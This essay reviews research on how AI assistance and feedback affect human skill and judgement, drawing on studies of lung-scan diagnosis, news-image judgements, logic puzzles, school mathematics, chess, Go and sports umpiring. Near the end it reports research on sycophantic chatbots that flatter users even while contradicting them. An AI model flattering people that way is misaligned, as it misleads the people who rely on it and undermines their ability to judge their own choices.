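In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Randomly chosen participants learned what each couple had actually done. They followed the AI more than the other participants did, but their predictions improved only modestly. Some went further than the AI's forecast, and others did the opposite of what it suggested. People who had followed the AI and found that it had misled them trusted it less on the next couples.

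The small improvement makes sense for this task. If an AI gives a couple a 30% chance of wanting a second date and they do want one, the forecast may still have been good. Only ten couples counted, so people had little evidence for judging the forecasts overall. By contrast, the students with the helpful and unhelpful assistants could learn a lot from four right answers, because their assistant was either always right or always wrong.

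People sometimes follow a faulty AI even on puzzles with clear solutions. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that tempt them towards a wrong answer, and secretly varied whether the AI assistant was accurate. In the first experiment, access to an accurate AI raised people's scores by 25 percentage points, and access to a faulty one lowered them by 15. In a later experiment, the faulty AI still made people less accurate when they were paid for each correct answer and given feedback. Across the three experiments, each person answered only about seven puzzles, so they had little time to learn which kind of AI they had.

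## Experiments that take the AI away and test people on new cases

People in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment had access to the AI while they answered, so they could have copied its answers without learning anything. Testing people on new cases without the AI rules out both copying and remembering old answers.

An unaided test still needs a comparison group, because people improve with practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), people solved logic puzzles by putting objects in the right order. Those who never asked the AI for help placed 2.0 objects correctly per minute at the start of the session and 3.9 at the end. The new cases also have to be about as difficult as the earlier ones, or a change in scores may come mostly from the difference in difficulty.

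Before researchers took the AI away, it may have judged a person's answer, supplied an answer, or given a hint. Only judging the person's answer counts as AI decision feedback, but the experiments with the clearest unaided tests mostly studied AI-supplied answers and hints.

### Lung scans

In two experiments, AI help made medical students better at diagnosing lung scans on their own. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, recruited students with no experience of reading such scans. The AI outlined the suspicious lump in each scan, listed features such as its volume and density, and gave a probability that it was cancer. The outline and features were hints, and the probability was close to an answer, but the AI never judged the students' own diagnoses. The answer key did not depend on the AI, because surgery had confirmed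 the cancers and the benign lumps had not changed significantly in three years.

In the first experiment, 336 students heard a lecture and then attended a 25-minute workshop, where an instructor went through ten cases with or without the AI's output. They then diagnosed 30 scans, again with or without the AI. The paper gives each group's accuracy and the share of cancers it caught. Half of the scans showed cancer, so these two figures are enough to calculate the false-alarm rate and then estimate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).

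| AI in training | AI during the test | Correct | Cancers caught | Benign lumps called cancer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | 79% | 43% | 0.98 | −0.32 |
| Yes | No | 71% | 75% | 33% | 1.11 | −0.12 |
| No | Yes | 75% | 71% | 20% | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 84% | 21% | 1.80 | −0.09 |

Only the first two rows come from an unaided test. The students in the other two rows could see the AI's probability for each scan. Both groups did worse than the AI alone, which classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. They rejected about two thirds of its wrong predictions, so they weren't simply copying it, but their scores of 75% and 81% don't show how well they could have done without it.

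The students who had the AI only in training made fewer false alarms than the group that never had it, but they also caught 4 or 5 percentage points fewer of the cancers. Their cancer diagnoses were right 70% of the time, compared with 65% in the other group. He and colleagues conclude that this kind of training did not preserve "sensitivity", which in medicine means the share of cancers caught. Sensitivity in the sense of d′, the ability to tell cancers from benign lumps, went up slightly.

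The criterion changed more. Without the AI, students called 61% of the scans cancer, although only half were. After training with the AI, they called 54% cancer. If only their criterion had moved, they would have caught about 73% of the cancers, raised false alarms on 35% of the benign lumps and been right about 69% of the time. The small rise in sensitivity (d′) brought those figures to 75%, 33% and 71%. Of the three percentage points gained in accuracy, a little over two came from sensitivity and less than one from the criterion. The increase in missed cancers came entirely from the change in criterion.

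These are rough estimates from group averages. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy runs from 0 to 6 points, so the true gain in sensitivity could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Moving the criterion towards the true share of cancers was reasonable on this test, but a hospital might not want it, because missing a cancer is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. Out of 100 cancers and 100 benign lumps, these students would miss four more cancers and raise ten fewer false alarms.

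The second experiment, with 240 new students, gives stronger evidence of learning. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans and then diagnosed the last 15 alone. They got 88% of those last 15 right, compared with 78% for students who had never had the AI (the interval for the difference is 6 to 14 points). They also caught 10 points more of the cancers. Since their accuracy was higher by the same amount, their false-alarm rate must have been about 10 points lower. A change in criterion alone would have moved hits and false alarms in the same direction. If neither group leaned towards either answer, d′ was about 2.35 for the group that had used the AI and 1.54 for the group that had not.

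A third group saw only the outline and the probability, and only during training. It scored 82% on the last 15 scans, and its cancer detection rate was about 4 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI. The drop in cancer detection in the first experiment may therefore have been due to chance, or it may have been related to the extra features that the AI listed in that experiment.

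If the students had merely absorbed the AI's opinions, they should all have made the same mistakes afterwards. He et al. counted how many others in a group shared each student's errors, and the average fell from about 30 to 20 among students who had started with the AI. Part of that drop is automatic, because people who make fewer mistakes have fewer to share. A better check would be whether the students made mistakes on the kinds of scan that the AI got wrong, as Vicente and Matute's participants did. The students also read the unaided scans straight after the aided ones, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasted.

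### Real and fake news images

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), participants looked at news headlines with images and judged whether each pair was real or AI-generated. An AI chatbot then confirmed their verdict or tried to talk them out of it, in up to nine exchanges, and they judged the same pair again. The chatbot's comments were both feedback on the first verdict and advice on the second. After four such pairs, participants judged new ones without the chatbot. They completed three of these sessions, two weeks apart.

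Conversations with the chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed by an average of 21 percentage points. On new items, their unaided accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Rani and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have weakened people's ability to spot fakes.

The study can't establish that because, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, it had no control group that did the same task for four weeks without the AI. Participants may have become bored or careless by the third 40-minute session, and 67 of the original 105 remained in the analysis after dropouts and failed attention checks.

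Item difficulty is another problem. The researchers spread 49 items over the three sessions, and each person judged only four new ones per session without the AI. Their statistical model accounts for differences in people's skill but not in the items' difficulty. If the fakes in the last session were more convincing, accuracy would have fallen even if people's skill had not changed.

The details of the decline fit that explanation well. Accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had just become more inclined to answer "real", they should have got more of the real items right, unless they were already getting nearly all of them. More convincing fakes would produce this pattern, but so would a loss of the ability to spot fakes, and the study's results don't distinguish between the two.

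A lost skill should also show at the start of the next session, before people talk to the chatbot again. Accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with an interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues infer from this smaller decline that people partly recovered between sessions, and that the steeper decline reflects tiredness or short-term dependence on the AI. That is plausible, but the interval is wide enough that the two declines may not really differ.

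The study is more convincing as evidence that people did not improve. The feedback was almost always accurate, because the researchers had removed the six items that the AI misjudged. People who had been wrong changed their minds in 81% of the conversations, yet participants showed no sign of getting better at judging new items. One likely reason is that the chatbot searched the web for each headline and what it found applied only to that headline, so people got a corrected answer without a rule they could use on others.

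The way the chatbot talked to people may also have mattered. People whose conversations included guiding questions tended to do better on later fakes (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.047). But Rani and colleagues looked at 21 conversational strategies and several measures of accuracy, so a few correlations of that size would turn up by chance.

Participants' impressions were unreliable. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as sceptics who came to trust the AI. One complained in week 0 that the AI hadn't taught them anything, but said in week 4 that it had.

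### Logic puzzles

An AI that supplies part of the answer can speed people up without teaching them anything. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, had 132 people work out the order of six objects from clues. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without an AI, then alone again. Once per puzzle, one group could ask the AI for the position of one object and a second group could ask for the positions of three, while a third group had no AI. The help was always correct, and using it lowered their score by a fifth of a point if they solved the puzzle.

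Everyone, including the people without an AI, saw the full solution after every puzzle. The AI therefore let people do less of the reasoning but gave them no information that they wouldn't soon get anyway.

People were randomly assigned to groups, so comparing the groups gives the best evidence of what the AI caused. In the final phase, people who had been able to see one position placed fewer objects correctly per minute than people who had never had the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08). People who had been able to see three positions did about as well as those who had never had the AI. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing a single position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Sometimes the position only repeated information people already had from a clue.

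The paper's more striking result concerns the 24 heaviest users of the AI, who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles. The researchers matched each of them with a non-user who had been about as fast and accurate in the first phase. In the final phase, the heavy users took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.2 objects correctly, while their matches took 78 seconds and placed 5.0. The 36 light users were about as fast as their matches and perhaps slightly more accurate.

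This comparison can't show that heavy use caused the poor results, because people chose how often to ask. Someone who was getting tired or losing interest might ask for more help and also do badly later. Matching people on their first few minutes of work doesn't remove differences that emerged afterwards. Some non-users also had access to the AI but never used it, and they may have been unusually determined.

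The claim that the more informative AI widened the gap between strong and weak solvers has a similar problem. Weaker starters who could see three positions ended at 2.6 correct objects per minute, compared with 3.4 for weaker starters without an AI. Stronger starters ended at 5.2 with the three positions and 4.8 without an AI. The paper tests the gap within each group but not whether one gap was larger than the other, and each average comes from only about 20 people.

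In their follow-up with 124 people, Wu, Belem and colleagues improved on this by randomly varying how many points people lost each time they requested help. Each request revealed one position, and people could make as many as they liked. Those who lost 0.1 points per request made an average of 6.7 requests, and those who lost 0.18 points made 3.3. In the final phase, all the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had lost fewer points per request took longer.

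| Group | Seconds per puzzle in the final phase |
|---|---|
| No AI | 92 |
| Expensive help | 87 |
| Cheap help | 112 |

Easy access to help therefore seems to have left people slower but no less accurate, a smaller harm than the comparison of heavy and light users suggests. The follow-up also found that people who spent a larger share of their time reasoning before they asked for help tended to improve more, while the number of requests made no difference. That fits the idea that people learn by working on the problem themselves. But here too people chose how long to think, and the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero.

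### Answers on request in school and at chess

A much larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), found clearer harm. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, two of which used GPT-4. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT and gave answers on request. "GPT Tutor" had the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, with instructions to offer hints without giving the answer away. The control classes had only their notes and textbooks. Straight after practising, all the pupils took an exam on very similar problems without any help.

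An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores from which the table is calculated, out of 100.

| | Practice, with any help allowed | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

The pupils with GPT Base scored about 5 points lower on the exam than the control classes, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The paper describes this as a 17% reduction, which is correct but sounds larger because the scores were low to begin with. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no difference to exam scores. Judged by practice scores alone, it would have seemed an excellent teacher, and its users wrongly believed it had improved their exam results.

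Pupils seem to have done badly mainly because they asked GPT Base for the answer and skipped the work. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" They might also have learned its mistakes, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing problems it often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Reasoning errors, by far the more common kind, did not measurably increase the harm on the matching exam problem, but arithmetic errors may have increased it slightly.

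If that is right, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem, and pupils might rely on it even more. Current models are far better at school mathematics than the GPT-4 of 2023. It is less clear which of GPT Tutor's features prevented the harm because, unlike GPT Base, it both withheld answers and had the correct solution.

An experiment at chess clubs isolates the effect of answers on request more cleanly. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani had more than 200 players train on a custom platform for 12 weeks. According to its website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the program told all the players at important moments that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found it or showed them the move they had missed and explained why it mattered. Half of the players, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed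 the best move before they played.

In tests without the AI, players who had trained with the button had improved by 30%, and those who had trained without it by 64%. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, the two groups still differed in tests some weeks after the training ended, so this is the only one of these experiments with good evidence of a lasting effect.

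The button hurt players' learning in at least two ways, by making practice easier and by reducing how much of it they did. Poulidis's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, traces the loss to requests on problems that were difficult for the player but within reach. Asking for help with very easy or nearly impossible positions did little harm. Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made training feel less rewarding. Even so, their requests rose from about 5 per game in the first week to 11 in the last.

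They also knew that it was bad for them. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that when the researchers asked these players what training they would choose in future, the most popular answer, given by 40%, was training with no tips.

The chess experiment is strong evidence against the button, but it doesn't show that the feedback taught anyone, because both groups had the same feedback. Glessmer reports that both groups also improved more than club members who had not taken part. That comparison was not randomised. The participants had volunteered, put in extra practice and could earn bonuses of up to $150, any of which might explain the difference.

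### Why some studies found gains and others losses

| Experiment | What the AI did | What the comparison group had | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung scans, AI for the first 15 | Gave hints and a probable answer | The same scans without AI | 10 points better |
| Lung scans, AI in training | Gave hints and a probable answer | The same kind of workshop without AI | 3 to 4 points better |
| News images | Judged the person's answer | No comparison group | Fell by 15 points, cause unclear |
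| Logic puzzles | Supplied part of the answer | The same puzzles and solutions | Slightly worse or no different |
| Mathematics, GPT Base | Supplied answers on request | Notes and textbooks | 5 points worse |
| Mathematics, GPT Tutor | Gave hints | Notes and textbooks | No different |
| Chess with a button | Judged moves, gave hints and supplied answers on request | The same hints and judgements, no button | Less than half the improvement |

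The two experiments in which the AI judged people's answers can't show whether those judgements helped, because one had no comparison group and the other gave everybody the same judgements. The table can still show when other kinds of help leave people better or worse off.

One difference is whether the AI told people something that the comparison group didn't know. The medical students had little idea what a cancer looked like. The AI pointed to the lump and labelled it, usually correctly, while students who practised without the AI got no such information. In the logic puzzles, everyone saw the solutions, and at chess everyone saw the best moves they had missed. The AI in those experiments only gave people the answers sooner, before they had finished thinking. The smaller gain from AI in the training workshops fits this explanation less well, because the instructor in the workshop without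 AI gave similar information about each case.

The studies also differ in how much of the work people still had to do. He and colleagues argue that their students had to weigh the AI's output against the scan to reach a diagnosis, and the students' readiness to reject its wrong predictions supports this. A pupil can copy an answer from GPT Base without doing any such work. The results for GPT Tutor suggest that making people do the work can prevent harm without producing a gain.

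These explanations are only reasonable guesses, because they come from comparing experiments that also differed in task, participants and length. A single experiment could test both by varying whether people see the right answer after they decide and whether they can get it before.

Rationing AI help can reduce learning. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarises a trial in which students used an AI tutor while they studied. Students with unrestricted access gradually worked the tutor into their studying. Those with restricted access sent a burst of questions as soon as they could, which seemed to interrupt their studying, and they learned less. Making people wait for help may only work if they spend the wait thinking about the problem. The chess program rationed help too, but it also selected when to give it.

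Who benefits most is also unclear. In *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, AI improved the drafts that lawyers wrote with it, but only the senior lawyers did better than the control group on a later task without it. By contrast, in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), a five-week physics trial with 121 high school students, low achievers gained 0.67 standard deviations from AI hints, while high achievers had no reliable gain and became worse at managing their own learning. In the chess experiment, the button hindered stronger players' learning no less than weaker players'. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment lost less, but they too would have learned more without the button.

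## What records of chess players and tennis umpires show

Unlike players in the chess-club experiment, who received feedback on their moves whether they wanted it or not, players on Lichess have to ask for it. Those who ask may differ from those who don't. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) used more than five years of the site's records to study who asks and whether they improve.

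### Who asks for feedback on Lichess

Any Lichess player can have the chess engine Stockfish review a finished game for free. The review shows how much each move gained or lost and what the best move would have been. This feedback is almost always right. At his peak rating, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen would expect to win about 12 games in 1,000 against Stockfish.

Lichess shows whether a game has been reviewed, but not who requested the review. Riedl and Bogert therefore used games against bots (computer opponents), where the human player almost certainly requested it. They collected 403,010 games by 52,251 people, with at most 50 games per person, and used Stockfish to score the accuracy of each person's moves. Accuracy averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Stockfish is so much stronger than any human that its scores are close to correct, which avoids most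 of the circularity that would usually come from scoring people with the same engine that gave them feedback.

Players asked for feedback on about 15% of games, and most never asked. They asked after 21% of the games they won or drew, but only 11% of those they lost. Riedl and Bogert suggest that people avoid feedback that threatens their self-image. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to review their losses.

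In the simple analysis, players' accuracy relative to their own average did not change overall as they accumulated feedback. But each reviewed loss was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in later accuracy, and each reviewed win with a fall of 0.05. These effects are small, since ten reviewed losses would add only half a point.

Feedback may not have caused either effect. Suppose a player's skill never changes, but she happens to win most of her early games and reviews them. Her later games will then tend to fall below her overall average, because that average includes the early wins. Reviewing wins will seem to have made her worse, and by the same logic reviewing losses will seem to make people better. This distortion should shrink as the number of games per player grows, and the estimates do shrink:

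| Games included per player | Change in accuracy per reviewed loss | Change in accuracy per reviewed win |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| First 50 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| First 70 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Riedl and Bogert present these figures as a check that their results don't depend on the cutoff of 50 games. (The figures in the middle row differ slightly from those above because they cover nearly all the players.) The same pattern could appear if people learned most from their first few reviews.

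### Correcting for who seeks feedback

Riedl and Bogert were concerned about a different problem. A player who becomes keener on chess may ask for more feedback and also improve for other reasons, such as practising more. They tried to remove the influence of motivation in three steps:

1. They predicted whether a player would ask for feedback on a game. The prediction relied mainly on two facts that they hoped had no effect of their own on how well the player played: whether the player had used the feature before, and how many games other people had reviewed that day.
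2. They compared the prediction with what the player did. If the model gave a player a 20% chance of asking and she asked, the leftover is 0.8. If she didn't ask, it is −0.2. The leftover should reflect whatever the model could not see, including motivation.
3. They added this leftover to the analysis of accuracy, which in effect compares games with the same leftover. If it captures motivation, any remaining link between feedback and accuracy should be the effect of the feedback.

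They also added a second leftover, from a model that predicted whether the player would lose the game. That model used the player's recent results, how often they had been playing, whether they were new and how strong the opponent was.

With both residuals included in the model, the estimated effects of reviewing wins and losses were zero to two decimal places. Riedl and Bogert conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without the feedback.

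### Does the correction work?

The method works only if the facts used in the first step make some people more likely to get feedback for reasons unrelated to their progress. First use of the feature doesn't meet this condition well, because players choose when to try it. Someone might first ask for a review in the week she decides to take chess seriously, and she would probably have improved anyway. Riedl and Bogert adjust for how long people have been on the site and how many games they have played, but neither adjustment accounts for a sudden burst of enthusiasm.

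The first-use variable also predicts feedback requests suspiciously well. Its coefficient is 36.5 on a logarithmic scale, so having used the feature multiplies the odds of asking by several quadrillion. Learning that the feature exists can't have that large an effect. The variable most likely switches on with the first request itself, in which case it mostly records whether someone has ever asked for feedback.

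Other people's use on the same day is a better choice, because it can change for reasons unrelated to a player's motivation, such as the review servers being down. But it might also rise during a popular tournament, when the player might play differently too. It hardly predicted whether players asked for feedback, with a coefficient of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.02, so the correction depends almost entirely on first use.

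The second leftover has a more basic problem because it mostly records whether the player lost the game in which the researchers were measuring accuracy. People play worse in games they lose, and the paper's summary statistics imply that accuracy was about 5 points lower in lost games than in the rest. Players whose leftover was one unit higher were 5.17 points less accurate, which probably reflects little more than that gap. Riedl and Bogert instead interpret it as a sign that some people use feedback inefficiently or turn to it when they are struggling.

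Adjusting for the result could even hide real learning. If feedback made a player more accurate, she would win more often, but the analysis would compare her games only with others that ended the same way. This is like testing whether studying improves exam marks by comparing only students who got the same grade.

The paper's measures of certainty don't help much either. Its main table marks all the corrected effects of feedback as highly significant, although they all round to 0.00. It does the same for an estimate of the effect of experience that is smaller than its standard error.

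The study gives good reasons to distrust the apparent gains from feedback, but it doesn't establish that the true effect is zero. Even if the average effect is zero, players who study each mistake may learn from the feedback while others click through their wins. Riedl and Bogert had no measure of how closely anyone read it. The main analysis also covers only 8,304 of the 52,251 players, and players took an average of 53 days to play 50 games against bots, so slower learning might not appear. Players who skip the reviews may be doing puzzles instead, in which case an effect of zero could mean that feedback teaches about as much as other kinds of practice.

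Riedl and Bogert also argue that feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players. Stronger players gained 0.037 points per reviewed game and weaker players 0.021. But these figures are not corrected for motivation, so they don't show that feedback caused the gains.

### Fewer openings after updates to the review feature

Feedback may have changed how people played even if it didn't make them more accurate. Riedl and Bogert compared the variety of openings (the standard sequences of first moves) before and after 42 major updates to Lichess between 2020 and 2023. The release notes mentioned "analysis" for 24 of the updates and not for the other 18.

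In the 15 days after an analysis-related update, variety was 0.14 standard deviations lower than in the 15 days before (p = 0.043). It was 0.19 higher after the unrelated updates and hardly changed around 100 randomly chosen dates. With 30-day periods, variety fell by 0.27 standard deviations after analysis-related updates.

Riedl and Bogert describe this as causal evidence that AI feedback reduces variety. The updates are better evidence than players' own choices, since most players would not have known that one was coming. But the paper doesn't show that people asked for more feedback after the analysis-related updates. The updates came about every three weeks on average, so many of the periods before and after them overlap, and one update's effects could appear in another's results. People play about three million games a day on Lichess, but the paper, which describes its data as covering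 the whole platform, excludes days with fewer than 100 games. The data probably come from the games against bots, and the bots helped choose those openings.

If players converged on the same openings without becoming more accurate, they may have been following the engine's suggestions. This would fit the definition of suggestion only if they moved towards openings that the engine rated highly, and would have done so even if it had rated bad ones highly. Riedl and Bogert measured only how varied the openings were. Stockfish is almost never badly wrong, so we can't tell from these records how players would respond to false feedback.

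Another possible explanation, which Riedl and Bogert acknowledge, is that players dropped poor openings for better ones. The gain might be too small to show up in an accuracy score for a whole game, which averages about 35 moves. A player might also repeat an opening to practise what the review had shown her. Players who had received more feedback were slightly more likely to reuse a recent opening, though that result was not corrected for motivation. The zero effect on accuracy and the fall in variety also come from different comparisons. Checking whether accuracy changed around the same 42 updates would be a fairer test of whether players converged without improving.

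### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from the board game Go is much more encouraging. In March 2016 the AI program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and in 2017 programs stronger than any human became available to everyone. Professionals soon began studying with these programs but may not use them during matches, so every match tests how well they play without AI.

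*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo, a very strong Go program, estimated how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the best move. The quality of moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began leaving known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves; afterwards, it was about 0.1 points worse.

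Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They left out the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had also improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before, yet these moves had improved too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. Those replies had also improved.

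Together, these tests make it unlikely that players only remembered answers, though none is perfect. A player could have memorised a good move from a different program, and a familiar pattern can appear in one corner of an otherwise new board. The professionals seem to have learned something that worked in new positions, unlike the pupils who copied answers from GPT Base.

Choi, Kang and colleagues found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves from 2015 to 2019 (*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, 2023). Before the first AI program became public, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the AI's best move. Afterward, the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Players made fewer serious errors, and their worst mistakes were smaller. Younger players improved more than older ones. Players at every skill level improved, and the less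 skilled improved most. On Lichess, by contrast, stronger players seemed to gain more.

Because strong programs reached all professionals at about the same time, these studies have no group that went without them. Still, it is hard to think of anything else that could have ended decades of slow change so abruptly. It is less clear that feedback was responsible, because the match records don't show which players had a program review their own games, asked it for the best move, or watched programs play each other.

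The Go and Lichess results could both be right. The Go studies compare play with and without superhuman programs in the world. Riedl and Bogert compare people who use one feature more or less, when strong chess engines have already existed for decades. A Lichess player who never asks for a review can still use books, videos and opponents to learn ideas that came from engines. Professional Go players also earn their living from the game, and probably study more carefully than someone playing bots online.

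### Chess computers in the West and the Soviet Union

Early chess computers give researchers a way around the problem of motivation. They went on sale in Western countries in the late 1970s, but a microchip shortage kept them out of the Soviet Union, according to the podcast *Mastering the Game* (2023). Soviet players had no access until 1989, however motivated they were.

In *Training with AI* (2023), Gaessler and Piezunka used this difference to study over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. They found that access to chess computers improved people's play because the computers could replace scarce human training partners. According to Choi and colleagues, the benefit went to players who had started out weaker and had few chances to train.

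This is a much better substitute for random assignment than the first use of a button, but chess in the West and in the Soviet Union also differed in other ways, and those differences may have changed over time, especially around 1989.

Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players who trained with computers didn't learn to exploit the kinds of mistakes humans make, because the computers didn't make them. The players trained against computers but competed against people, the kind of mismatch that Hogarth and colleagues describe. The computers were mainly opponents, so the players' gains are better evidence for the effect of practice than for the effect of feedback on decisions.

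### Tennis umpires before and after Hawk-Eye

Tennis umpires did not choose whether to receive feedback. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge a call, and Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras and software, would show the whole stadium where the ball had landed. The umpires thus received feedback on calls they had already made, and any call shown to be wrong was overturned.

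*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on whether tennis umpires' calls were correct. Hawk-Eye, which has an average error of 3.6 millimetres, recorded every bounce, whether or not a player challenged the call. It had also recorded bounces at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. The researchers could therefore compare the umpires' original calls in 109 matches without review and 589 matches with it.

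The table shows mistakes per 100 calls on balls that landed within 100 millimetres of the line.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, umpires called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Ball was in, umpires called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All mistakes | 13.9 | 12.5 |

After adjusting for differences between the matches, Almog and colleagues estimate that the overall mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, but this drop was not statistically reliable. The balance between the two kinds of mistake changed more clearly. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres in.

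This looks mainly like a shift in criterion. If half of the balls in the table were in, the umpires' sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 2.2 to 2.3. Their criterion moved from 0.12, a slight reluctance to call balls in, to almost exactly zero. Counting only total mistakes would miss most of this change.

The umpires may have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many balls out, but they also had a practical reason to call more balls in. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point ends with a clear winner. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. Umpires who wanted to avoid such arguments would have called more balls in even if they had learned nothing about their own errors.

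The average also combines different results for serves and other shots. On serves that landed within 20 millimetres of the line, umpires' mistake rate was 7.3 percentage points higher with review than without it. On other shots within 100 millimetres, it was 2.3 points lower, although that result is less certain. Serves travel nearly twice as fast, so extra attention may help less.

Calls also changed during matches. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, umpires called more of the later close balls in, and after it overturned an "in" call, they called more of them out. Almog and colleagues found that later calls shifted towards "in" by 11.5 points more after an overturned "out" call than after a confirmed one (p = 0.004). The corresponding shift towards "out" after an overturned "in" call was 6.7 points (p = 0.078). So the content of the feedback seems to have mattered, not just the experience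 of being challenged. But players chose which calls to challenge, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than random assignment would give.

Tournaments weren't randomly assigned to have review, either. Only seven tournaments in the data had no review, and nearly all of them took place before the tournaments that did. A senior official told the researchers that training, assessment and instructions to line judges had not changed substantially. When the researchers compared only tournaments that appeared both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically reliable.

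### Baseball umpires under a similar system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. Umpires still decide whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, but players can challenge the decision, and an automated system then settles it. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026, including about 8,300 challenged ones.

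The boundary that umpires applied (their criterion) moved inwards in 2026, further than the trend since 2015 would predict. How sharply they distinguished pitches on either side of it (their sensitivity) stayed close to its existing trend. The same pattern appeared in tennis. Some of the 2026 shift may be unrelated to feedback, because the league changed its official definition of the strike zone at the same time.

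When the system overturned a call because an umpire's zone had been too small, the umpire called a larger zone near that edge for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the change by the start of the umpire's next game, though they could not rule out that a small change remained. Aberg and Herzog's participants had also lost their shift in criterion by the next day.

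### What records and experiments can each reveal

Records can show how feedback works when people are free to ignore it. Players ask for feedback half as often after a loss, which researchers would miss in an experiment that gives everyone feedback after every game. If people avoid feedback on their mistakes, a program that teaches well in an experiment could still teach very little in ordinary use.

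These records also cover changes that are too slow or too widespread to study in a laboratory. The dots experiment gave people 30 trials with each algorithm, while the Go records follow professionals for years after the programs appeared. Researchers could not observe a population-wide fall in the variety of openings by testing people separately for an hour.

Short experiments are better at isolating a cause because researchers can decide at random who gets feedback and keep everything else the same. On Lichess, motivation and feedback go together, and in tennis the feedback arrived along with public embarrassment and arguments over replayed points.

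Experimenters can also give wrong feedback on purpose. Stockfish and Hawk-Eye are so accurate that a person who trusts them blindly will usually do as well as one who understands why they are right. Vicente and Matute chose the errors their AI made, so they knew where to look for them afterwards and could tell that people had absorbed them.

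## Chatbot feedback on choices with no answer key

Hawk-Eye shows a tennis umpire where the ball landed, but someone who asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend fairly has nothing comparable to check the answer against. A man who skipped a friend's birthday dinner to finish some work can find out whether his friend was hurt, but that doesn't reliably show whether his decision was fair. Without a record of which choices were right, researchers can't calculate hit rates or false-alarm rates for the man or the chatbot, so they can't measure the sensitivity (d′) of either.

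Spending decisions leave more of a record but are also hard to judge. A woman who spends her savings on a long trip knows what it cost. Whether the decision was wise depends on how much the trip meant to her and how her life would have gone if she had stayed home, which she never finds out.

This makes flattery hard to detect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, point out that a chatbot can flatter people even while contradicting them. For example, it might reply "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong."

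### How often chatbots approve

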